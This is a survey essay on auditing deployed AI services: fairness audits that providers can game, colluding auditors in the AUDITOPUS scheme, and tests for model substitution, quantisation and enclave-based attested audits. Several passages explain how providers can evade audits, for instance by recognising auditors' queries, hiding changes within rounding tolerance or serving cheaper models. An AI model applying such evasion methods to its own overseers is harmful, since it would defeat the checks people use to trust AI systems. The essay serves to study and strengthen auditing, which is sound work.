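The strength of the check depends on τ, the largest distance from the labels that the auditor accepts, and δ, the distance between the labels and the nearest set of perfectly fair answers. If the labels show no gap, δ is 0 and the auditor cannot detect manipulation, because making the answers fairer doesn't take them further from the labels. If δ equals τ, detection is certain.

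The paper's formula for the cases in between seems to have a sign error, since it gives a probability of 1.16 for two queries and δ half of τ. With the sign corrected and δ a tenth of τ, the chance of detection is about 20% with 100 queries and 98% with 1,000. The auditor doesn't know where the provider's true answers lie, so these figures assume they are equally likely to be anywhere within distance τ of the labels. The paper also assumes that an honest provider's true answers are always within τ of the labels, so its guarantee of no false accusations holds only if the auditor has set τ high enough.

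The experiments were less encouraging. When a model judged whether celebrities in photographs were smiling, the gap a provider could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor used more examples. But a provider could still hide part of the gap from an auditor with 5,000 examples when the model predicted another attribute of the same photographs, or whether people in Minnesota had jobs. Without a strict limit on errors, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points.

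The smiling task was different because it is easy enough that good models rarely get it wrong, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. On a harder task, even models that haven't been manipulated make many errors, and the auditor has to tolerate more of them, which leaves room for manipulation. Lending and hiring are probably worse still. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but nobody learns whether the people it rejected would have.

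The auditor can also compare the answers with a second source that it trusts to reflect the real service. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on US census data. Their method detected manipulation 70% of the time using 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, even though the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names, with 94.2% accuracy. The second source can therefore be imperfect, but the provider must not be able to manipulate it too.

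### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues try to keep the provider from knowing which answers the auditor will use. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The provider runs its model on all of them and stores the answers. The auditor then picks some inputs at random, looks up only those answers, and calculates the gap.

The lookup uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which one. The auditor makes a list of 0s with a single 1 at the position it wants, encrypts the list and sends it to the provider. The provider combines the encrypted list with its database by matrix multiplication and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. Before any lookups, the provider sends a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of the stored answers that doesn't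 reveal them but lets the auditor later check that the provider hasn't changed them.

The method takes little computation. A lookup took about a millisecond in a 128-kibibyte database, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers. The provider doesn't have to modify its model, and the auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which should make companies with trade secrets more willing to take part.

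Hiding the selection doesn't reveal a lie by itself. For that, the auditor includes some "canaries", inputs for which it already knows the provider's true answer. If the provider has altered m of its n answers, the chance of catching it with k canaries is

1 − (1 − q · m/n)^k,

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. The table gives some of the results with 50 canaries, for a provider that wants to hide half its gap.

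| Dataset and groups | True gap | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.164 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS (reoffending), gender | 0.148 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 0.028 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay (hate speech), language | 0.008 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Godinot and colleagues calculated these chances from their formulas, not from trials. The chances are lowest for HateDay, where the gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up 8% of the data. With five canaries instead of 50, the best result in the table falls from 90% to 21%.

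The improvement may also be smaller than the table suggests. The chance of altering a canary depends on the share of answers that the provider changes. Doubling the number of candidates raises that share only because a provider who can't see the auditor's selection has to leave itself a safety margin. The paper's theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, but fewer may be enough. In all seven test settings, the theorem's margin was larger than the permitted gap, so the calculations assume that the provider removes its whole gap instead of half. A provider willing to take a greater risk of failing could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch.

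The canaries are also harder to obtain than the paper implies. It suggests that crowdworkers could label them, but the COMPAS model in the race test was only 67% accurate, so an honest provider's answers would differ from about a third of correct labels. The auditor needs to know what answers the model gives customers, so it has to query the public service without the provider recognising it. The candidate set must also resemble the provider's real customers, which brings back the problem that P2NIA was meant to solve.

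### What the audit can't guarantee afterwards

Even if the auditor overcomes all this and gets true answers from the real model, the provider could deploy a different model the next day. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how unfair the new model could be if it has to give the same answers as before on every input the auditor checked, but can give any answers on the rest.

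Consider a lender with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and the same approval rates as before. A new model could widen the gap by approving the 400 men it had refused and refusing the 500 women it had approved. That makes N = 900 decisions that could change for the worse. If the auditor checks B of them, the gap can still grow by at least

(N − B)/s,

where s is the size of the larger group. With B = 100, the increase is 800/1,000 = 0.80, so the gap could go from 0.10 to 0.90. The auditor would have to check all 900 to rule out any increase. This already assumes that the auditor spends every query on a decision that could change for the worse, which a random sample would not do.

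An audit that must also measure the current gap accurately offers less protection, because the auditor can't spend all its queries on the decisions most open to change. If the auditor queries equal numbers of men and women and its estimate must be within 0.05 of the true gap, the guaranteed increase in the example rises from 0.80 to about 0.84. With a million applicants in each group and 1,000 queries, the increase is about 0.90 whether or not the audit also measures the current gap. An audit of a large service therefore guarantees almost nothing about the next model, unless something else prevents the provider from changing the model.

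No lender would want to approve every man and refuse every woman, so the example shows the largest possible gap, not a likely one. The calculation also assumes that the new model can produce any pattern of answers. When Verma and colleagues tested logistic regression and small neural networks, the gap always grew by less than the theoretical maximum. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, it hardly grew once the auditor had checked about 50 cases, because a simple model can't change its other answers much while keeping those 50 the same.

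Large models can fit a wider range of data. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, 2024) proves that if a model can fit any data, no way of choosing queries does better than picking them at random. A provider could use such a model without giving up much accuracy. In the experiments in Godinot's thesis, the settings that made a model hardest to audit reduced its accuracy by less than 1% in nearly every case.

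Verma and colleagues suggest repeated audits and monitoring after deployment, which would at least shorten the time for which a change goes unnoticed.

### Several auditors, some of them dishonest

The audits described so far assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system, AUDITOPUS, divides an audit among many auditors and allows for the possibility that some of them secretly work for the provider.

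Using several auditors makes sense even if all are honest, because a hospital or an employer may have realistic test cases but too few of them, and privacy law may prevent it from sharing them. In AUDITOPUS, each auditor queries the model with its own cases and shares only four counts: the number of queries it sent and the number of favourable answers it received for each of two groups. Adding up everyone's counts gives exactly the gap that a single auditor with all the cases would have found. The auditors' separate estimates can be almost useless. When Biswas and colleagues divided the cases very unevenly among 20 auditors, the middle 90% of the estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1.

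The auditors can't check one another's counts because they never see the queries behind them. In a simple version of the audit, where 20 honest auditors reported once, adding two dishonest ones made a gap of 0.23 look smaller than the permitted 0.05. The usual remedy, taking the median or discarding extreme values, works badly here because an honest hospital with unusual patients also reports extreme values.

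AUDITOPUS therefore compares each auditor with its own past. The audit runs for up to 150 rounds. In each round, every auditor sends 300 queries and passes its signed running totals to its neighbours, who pass them on. An honest auditor draws its cases at random from a fixed collection, so its figures stay fairly steady. If a dishonest auditor keeps adjusting its counts to cancel out the others', its figures will differ from its earlier ones.

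For each new report, the other auditors check three figures: the share of queries from each group and the rate of favourable answers in each of the two groups. They work out how many standard deviations each figure lies from what the auditor's history predicts. The largest of these, capped at 8, is the suspicion score S, and the report gets a weight of

1/(1 + S)².

Suppose an auditor's past reports show favourable answers for half of one group. If it now reports 80 favourable answers out of 150, that is 0.8 standard deviations above the expected 75, and the report gets a weight of about 0.30 if the other two figures are no more unusual. If it reports 150 out of 150, that is 12 standard deviations above, and the weight is 1/81, or about 0.01. Honest reports therefore also lose weight, but much less. An auditor's first report always gets full weight because there are no earlier reports to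 compare it with.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system on two language models with 20 honest auditors and up to 19 dishonest ones. A Llama model guessed people's occupations from short biographies, and a Qwen model judged whether online comments were toxic. All six cases in the table were unfair by the auditors' standard, which is a gap of more than 0.05. The percentages are how often the audit wrongly passed the model, averaged over 1 to 19 dishonest auditors.

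| Case | True gap | No defence | Median | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nurse", men and women | 0.272 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| "Physician", men and women | 0.148 | 97% | 46% | 0% |
| "Teacher", men and women | 0.063 | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| Toxic comments, Christian and Muslim | 0.228 | 95% | 42% | 0% |
| Toxic comments, Christian and Jewish | 0.190 | 99% | 33% | 0% |
| Toxic comments, Black and White | 0.060 | 97% | 68% | 78% |

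AUDITOPUS never passed a model with a large or moderate gap, even when 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest. It can't tolerate many more, because the final verdict in these tests uses the median of all the auditors' estimates, which is unreliable without an honest majority. Someone also has to collect the estimates, and Biswas and colleagues suggest a regulator. The system therefore still needs a party that everyone trusts to report the result, though not to measure it.

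AUDITOPUS clearly failed in the last row of the table, where it passed the model half the time when every auditor was honest and every time when 19 were dishonest. The weighting discounts some honest reports that are unusual by chance, which moved the estimate by about 0.01, and the true gap was only 0.01 above the limit. This failure is less serious than it looks from the 78%, because the average error was only 0.028, well below the margin of error in the lending example. But a regulator with a strict cut-off should expect unreliable verdicts for models close to it.

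The good results also depend on how the dishonest auditors behave. Biswas and colleagues assume that these auditors work with the provider but not with each other, and that the organisers have approved every participant, so nobody can join under several names. In the tests, the dishonest auditors revised their false counts in every round, which is what the suspicion score is designed to detect. The researchers acknowledge that participants who stay consistent can evade similar checks in other settings. They argue that staying consistent here would make dishonest auditors less able to cancel out the honest reports, but their experiments don't include auditors who do this.

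AUDITOPUS also assumes that the provider can't tell the auditors' queries from ordinary traffic. This is more plausible for hospitals and employers sending real cases than for a regulator using a dedicated API. If the provider did recognise the queries, it could give even 39 honest auditors the same false answers, and comparing their reports would not reveal the problem.

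## Checking that customers are served the model that was audited

Customers learn nothing about a service from an audit if a different model answers their requests. Some of the clearest evidence that this happens comes from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a program that guesses which known model wrote a set of replies. In 11 of the 24 cases, the best match was not the advertised model. Two of the services answered requests for GPT-5 with text that resembled that of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

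Four of the 11 cases don't look like cost-cutting, because the best match was a newer or larger model than the one ordered. In those cases, LLMmap may have confused two closely related models. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was being served, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

A correct match doesn't guarantee normal performance either. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but through them the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

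Developers also switch models themselves, sometimes for reasons other than saving money. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that OpenAI moved ChatGPT conversations on sensitive topics to a more conservative model, which angered subscribers who had chosen a different one. An auditor whose test prompts avoided those topics would have missed the switch.

### Substitution as a statistical test

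Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat the problem as a statistical test. Let P_ref(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives reply y to prompt x, and P_API(y|x) the probability that the service does. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that the provider is honest,

P_API(y|x) = P_ref(y|x) for every prompt x that customers might send,

and rejects it if the replies differ too much. A good test rarely accuses an honest provider and has high power, which is the chance of catching a dishonest one.

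A provider can make the difference hard to see. It can quantise the model, which means storing the weights with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 16. This saves memory and changes the replies only slightly. It can also send just a share ρ of requests to a substitute, so that the replies follow a mixture:

P_API = (1 − ρ) · P_ref + ρ · P_sub.

Methods that rely only on text did badly against both tricks. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of its 8-bit copies, but they were right only 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, about as accurate as guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart and 80% accurate for larger and smaller models of one family. Asking a model for its name reveals its family at best, and a hidden instruction can make the model give another name.

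Model equality testing, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares two collections of replies. Let k(a, b) be the number of positions at which replies a and b have the same token (word or piece of a word). The test calculates

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are replies from the reference model and y and y′ are replies from the service. If any two replies to a prompt share 10 tokens on average, whichever side they come from, the result is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. If replies from different sides share only 8, it is 4. The auditor then shuffles the two collections together many times to see how often chance alone gives a value that large.

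For smaller models, this test detected the 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time, even when the copy produced every reply. It worked better for larger models, but its detection rate fell to about 5% when the copy produced a fifth of the replies. Cai and colleagues had set the test to wrongly flag honest providers 5% of the time, so in that case it did no better than chance.

Quantisation hardly changed benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%. Benchmarks can expose a much weaker model, but a provider could recognise the published questions and send only those to the audited model.

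Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token, and they are sensitive to small changes in the weights. But the same model gave slightly different values on different software and graphics chips, so the auditor has to allow some difference. The auditor also needs a copy of the model, and the provider has to reveal the log probabilities. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed, including AWS Bedrock and Anthropic, revealed none.

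### How API-TAIL separates settings from substitution

Honest providers also choose settings that change a model's replies, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Many exclude very unlikely words, penalise repetition or add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. They rarely document these choices, so an auditor who compares the service with one standard set-up may mistake an unusual setting for a different model.

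*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a broader hypothesis, that the replies came from the advertised model under some legitimate combination of settings. The method relies on the fact that a setting shifts all the replies together, whereas a substitute model that answers only some requests adds individual replies that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write.

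The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, collects one reply to each, and runs the replies through its own copy of the advertised model. For each token, the copy gives the surprisal s, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. The reply's score at temperature T is

z(T) = Σ[s(T) − H(T)] / √Σσ²(T),

where H is the surprisal to expect if the copy had chosen the token itself, σ² is the variance, and the sums run over all tokens in the reply. If a reply has a total surprisal of 60, an expected total of 45 and a total variance of 25, its score is (60 − 45)/5 = 3.

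The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero, which removes most of the shift due to settings. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set a limit on this count, it generates replies from its own copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The limit is the number that none of these configurations exceeds more than 5% of the time, and in the experiments it was between 5 and 8.

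An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Across 26 honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The table shows how often 200 requests revealed a substitute model when the services used their default settings and gave replies of up to 400 tokens.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 5% of replies | 10% | 25% |
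|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from simulated audits, in which the researchers mixed real replies from the substitutes with replies from their own copy of the advertised model. Detection was harder when replies were at most 30 tokens long. When the older Qwen release from another company supplied 10% of these short replies, API-TAIL detected the substitution only 33% of the time. Two competing methods, one a version of model equality testing, never detected it under the same limits on false alarms.

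The second row shows a serious gap. The substitute is the same older release as in the first row, but served by its developer, and doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help. Perhaps the developer's settings make the older model use safer words, so fewer of its replies stand out.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which settings the auditor considers legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and similar penalties off the list, API-TAIL flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short replies. They also excluded ten unusual services from the 26. One of these openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Because the list of legitimate configurations includes 8-bit and 4-bit copies, the method isn't designed to detect the quantisation that the tests by Cai and colleagues missed,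 and a customer who has paid for the full-precision model needs a different check.

### How many replies an auditor must inspect

Suppose that 5% of a service's replies come from a substitute and that the auditor recognises every substitute it inspects. If it inspects n replies at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If a substitute model produced 5% of replies, an auditor who inspected 59 replies at random would have just over a 95% chance of inspecting at least one from the substitute. If it produced only 1% of replies, the auditor would need to inspect 299 for the same chance.

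If the auditor recognises only a share r of the substitutes it inspects, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − 0.05r)ⁿ. An auditor that recognises half needs 119 inspections, and one that recognises a fifth needs 299. Very small error rates make almost no difference. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural networks run by untrusted parties, calculates that supervising 5% of results with an error rate of one in 1,000 catches 4.995% of cheating.

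False alarms are harder to deal with. If each inspection has a 1% chance of flagging a genuine reply, 59 inspections of an honest provider will produce at least one flag 45% of the time. The auditor therefore has to test whether there are more flags than false alarms would explain, as API-TAIL does, rather than condemn a provider on one flag. This takes more replies and makes small amounts of substitution hard to detect. If 5% of replies come from the substitute, a batch of 200 contains about ten of them, and in the Qwen tests with long replies, at least six had to stand out for the substitution to be detected.

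The calculation also assumes that the auditor samples what customers get. A provider that used the substitute only at busy hours would pass every inspection made at night. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method that estimates the share of diverted requests without using the model's weights. From a single reply to its standard test prompt, the method told models apart with a score of about 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a provider could learn to recognise the standard prompts, just as it could learn to recognise benchmarks.

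### Recording the work and repeating parts of it

Auditors can recognise substitutes much more reliably if the provider cooperates. With the shared seed that Karvonen and colleagues use, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with a score above 0.999 on the same scale. If the provider also sends compressed activations, two tokens are enough. Either way, the auditor needs the weights to run its own copy of the model.

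Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed a system called AFTUNE for clients who never see the weights. It covers both the fine-tuning of a provider's model on the client's data and the later use of that model. It works as follows:

1. Before signing any contract, the provider publishes a commitment to its base model.
2. During fine-tuning, the provider divides the work into blocks, such as four layers over eight training steps. It stores the values that pass between blocks and sends the client a hash, or fingerprint, of each.
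3. When training is over, the client chooses some blocks at random.
4. An enclave on the provider's side checks the stored values for those blocks against the hashes, repeats the calculations, and tells the client whether the results agree.

When customers use the model, each request counts as one step and the blocks divide only the layers.

The client can rely on hashes that the provider calculated because each block starts from values that its neighbours produced, and the chain leads back to the published base model and the client's own data. The provider also has to send the hashes before it knows which blocks the client will choose. The enclave will detect a forged block whenever the client picks it.

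For two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, recording slowed fine-tuning by 11% to 36% and used 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 training examples. These fine-tuning tests used SGD, a simple training algorithm. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, the slowdown for the smaller model rose from 21% to 33%. When the models answered requests, recording slowed them by 4% to 15% and used at most 4 megabytes per request.

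A provider that replaces the whole model leaves errors in every block, so the client should need to check only one block of a reply. The earlier calculation then applies almost unchanged. In one configuration of the 8-billion-parameter model, the enclave took 12.5 seconds to verify a request, so 59 inspections would take about 12 minutes. Small changes are much harder to find. If a provider alters 10% of the parameters during one training step, a client who checks half of the blocks has a 50% chance of noticing.

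The enclave must also tolerate small rounding differences between machines, and a provider could hide changes within that tolerance. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changes just large enough to alter an answer could be as small as normal rounding errors. They recommend at least 32-bit precision for verifying inference. That would demand a lot of commercial services, since the ordinary services in the API-TAIL study that stated a precision advertised 16-bit or 8-bit weights.

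The client must hold the hashes and its own data, trust the enclave, and know that the committed base model is the one that was audited. A commitment shows only that the provider keeps using the same model. To link that model to the audit, the auditor would have to calculate the fingerprint from the weights it tested.

### Checking one path through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, do without an enclave. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. When it answers a query, it also sends a commitment to all the activations it calculated along the way. The client replies with a random number, which selects one unit in the output layer, one of the units that feed into it, and so on back to the input. The provider must then reveal the weights and activations needed to check each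 unit on this path:

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ · aᵢ),

where aⱼ is the activation of unit j, the aᵢ are the activations that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. Suppose a unit receives the values 2 and 1 with weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its activation should be 0.7. If the provider ran another model and committed to 0.9, the client will notice.

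Testing single units at random would work less well, because related models behave almost identically in their early layers. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version and found average differences of about 0.01 in the first block of layers and 0.27 in the last. A complete path always includes late layers and ends at the input, which the client knows.

The method is fast. On the same computer, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations of Llama-2-7B, while zkLLM, a system that proves the whole calculation in zero knowledge, took 388 seconds to produce its proof. The client's check took 12 milliseconds. The client needs only the commitment, not a copy of the model, but it has to download about 3.4 megabytes per check, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

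In return, the client gets a weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues show that their test catches a provider that runs a noticeably different model and commits to that model's real activations. They also tried to forge activations for Llama-2-7B by numerical optimisation, and all 3.5 million paths they checked showed large errors. The guarantee does not cover a quantised copy that gives nearly the same answers, or a provider that makes up activations in some cleverer way. If a provider changes one unit in a layer of N, a single path detects the change with a probability of at most 1/N, so in a layer of 4,096 units the client would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of detection.

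The formula also requires an exact match, so a working version would need a tolerance for rounding, like AFTUNE's. Because every check reveals some real weights, a provider with a secret model may not want to offer the check to the public.

### When the fear of being caught is enough

Both systems rely on deterrence to make up for what sampling misses. Jin and colleagues argue that a single detection "permanently destroys trust". Anchuri and colleagues argue that a rational provider facing severe penalties won't risk even a small chance of being caught.

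*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) gives the condition for a provider that has paid a deposit. Cheating on one reply doesn't pay if

c · α · S ≥ Δ,

where c is the chance of an audit, α the share of the deposit that a cheat forfeits, S the deposit and Δ the saving from using the cheaper model. If the provider saves one cent per reply, auditors check 1% of replies and a cheat loses everything, a deposit of $1 is enough. This assumes that an audit always recognises cheating. If it did so only once in 4,096 times, the deposit would have to be $4,096.

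Neither AFTUNE nor the path check requires a deposit, so the penalty would have to come from lost customers, a contract or a court. That may deter a large cloud company, but it is less likely to deter the resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied, since anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17 services and four of the 17 have already closed. A reseller also couldn't take part in these checks on its own, because it doesn't have GPT-5's weights or activations.

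### Who can run each check

An auditor has to compare the service with something, and the kind of reference it needs largely determines who can do the checking.

| Check | Reference needed | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, model equality testing | Replies from the genuine model | Customers and rivals, if they can get genuine replies |
| API-TAIL | The weights | Anyone for an open model; otherwise the developer or an auditor with the weights |
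| Log probabilities, shared seeds | The weights, plus values or seeds from the provider | The same people, if the provider cooperates |
| AFTUNE | A commitment, plus an enclave that can read the weights | A customer, if the provider cooperates |
| Path check | A commitment; each check reveals some weights | A customer in principle, but probably an auditor bound to secrecy if the model is secret |

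For open models, a customer or a rival company with a graphics processor can run API-TAIL without anyone's permission. A developer can do the same when another company hosts its closed model. Anthropic, for example, could buy Claude's replies from Bedrock like any other customer and check them against its own weights.

The hardest case is a closed model that its own developer serves. Zhang and colleagues used the developers' official APIs as their reference, which works for checking resellers but not the developers themselves. Outsiders could compare saved replies from the official service with later ones, which might reveal a change but not whether the saved replies came from the audited model. To establish that, someone must have had access to the model during the audit and kept a reference, either the weights, a large set of replies or a commitment calculated from the weights. An auditor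 that kept only replies must rely on the text comparisons that failed to detect quantisation. Checking against a commitment requires the provider's cooperation each time.

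## Audits run inside sealed hardware

To fingerprint a closed model, an auditor has to run a calculation on its weights, which developers rarely share with outsiders. Auditors also don't want to send developers their test questions. With an enclave, the developer loads the model, the auditor loads the questions, and the machine releases the result without revealing the weights or the questions.

### The mutual privacy problem

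*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an outside evaluation must protect both the model's developer and the evaluator, and that current methods neglect the evaluator. If the developer can see the evaluator's work, outsiders have less reason to trust the evaluator's independence or results.

Auditors keep their questions secret partly so that developers can't prepare for them, but questions can also get into a model's training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 language models. An auditor who uses a developer's API sends every question in readable form, and the developer may store the questions and later train on them. Developers often promise to not keep the questions, but the auditor can't check whether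 they do.

Some questions are also dangerous or classified, such as those a government might use to test what a model knows about biological weapons. Beers and Toner (2025) add in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that auditors who could keep their questions secret could treat them as intellectual property, which would make auditing more viable as a private business.

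An auditor can download an open model's weights and run the test on its own computers, but this is rarely possible with a closed model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

The two sides could give both secrets to an intermediary they trust, but a suitable one is hard to find. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* gives the example of a study that combines data from a hospital and a bank. The intermediary would have to understand both healthcare and banking, but organisations with that expertise usually work in those industries and so may have a conflict of interest. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for using data without sharing it, proposes using an enclave as the intermediary.

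### How enclaves and attestation work

A company that rents out an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory. It can also run different software from what the customer asked for and send back false results. An enclave is designed to prevent both. Trask and colleagues describe roughly the following steps:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
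2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who reads the memory from outside sees only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer calculates a hash of the next, from the firmware up to the application. Changing a single character of a program gives a different hash.
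4. The enclave creates a new pair of keys for communication. A party that wants to use the enclave sends it a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes and the new public key.
5. The party checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and makes sure that its random number is there. The number shows that nobody has reused an old report.
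6. If everything matches, the party encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them.

A hash is useful only if the party knows which software it stands for. The designers of an enclave's software can publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. Not every party has to do this, because one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitute. The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed, so the parties have to trust the manufacturer for them.

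Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need sealing too. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support this. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GPU signs its own report, which a program in the main enclave compares with reference values from NVIDIA. The program also checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificate. The processor and the GPU then encrypt all data they exchange.

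Attestation shows which software is running, but not that the software is safe. A genuine enclave can run a program that copies all its data out, or one that lets an administrator log in and make changes after the chip has signed the report. Schambach and colleagues warn that in ordinary cloud set-ups, an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud software, can open a command line inside a sealed virtual machine and read what it holds. Their system therefore releases decryption keys only to the application itself, after checking its hash.

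### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test a secret model with secret questions, and then to prove to customers that they are getting the model that was tested. Before the audit, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the dataset, which the provider does not see.

The first step is optional. If the provider's model M is too large for the audit machine, the provider loads it into an enclave that quantises it, producing a smaller version M_q. The enclave hashes both models and signs a statement that M_q came from M. The provider can then serve the full model to customers while the auditor tests the smaller one. Schnabl and colleagues regard an audit of M_q as a valid approximation of an audit of M, but the signed statement doesn't show that the two models behave alike.

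For the audit itself, the provider and the auditor each check the attestation of a new enclave. The provider then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program AC and dataset AD. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops them from tampering with the hashes. The test program produces a single overall result R, and the enclave signs the statement

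A(M_q, AC, AD → R),

which ties the result to the hashes of the model, the program and the dataset. Because only one result comes out, a malicious test program has little room to smuggle out the weights.

The enclave then publishes the statement in a public log. Readers can see that a model with a certain hash got a certain result on a certain test, but they can't see the weights or the questions. If the auditor later changes the questions or the provider changes the model, the hashes will no longer match those in the log.

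When a customer uses the service, the provider loads its model into another enclave, which fetches the statements from the log and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and the audit result. A hospital could keep a record that each diagnosis came from the classifier that scored 95% in the audit. If a diagnosis turned out to be badly wrong, the hospital could show a regulator the record as evidence that the audit had missed something.

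This is a much stronger check on model substitution than comparing replies. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a quantised copy is as easy to detect as a completely different model, unless the provider registered the copy in the first step. The customer needs neither the weights nor a large sample of replies, but the provider has to run its everyday service in enclaves, not just the audit. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that customers can still extract information about the model through their prompts.

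### What the prototype and newer enclaves cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, using CPUs instead of GPUs. It ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarisation and responses to toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on the same number of CPU cores without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

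| | Enclave | No enclave, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that inference in the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. By the prices in the table, the multiple is about 48, and 21.7 matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. On either figure, most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubles the price. Speed is a bigger problem, because the enclave would take about 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes for the GPU. That would be acceptable for an auditor with a few hundred short questions, but too slow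 for a commercial service answering customers from such enclaves.

The enclave doesn't seem to have affected the quality of the answers. In a third run without an enclave, on twice as many cores, the 4-bit model answered 48.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance could explain the differences between the three runs. Each toxicity figure amounts to about a dozen replies, too few to compare.

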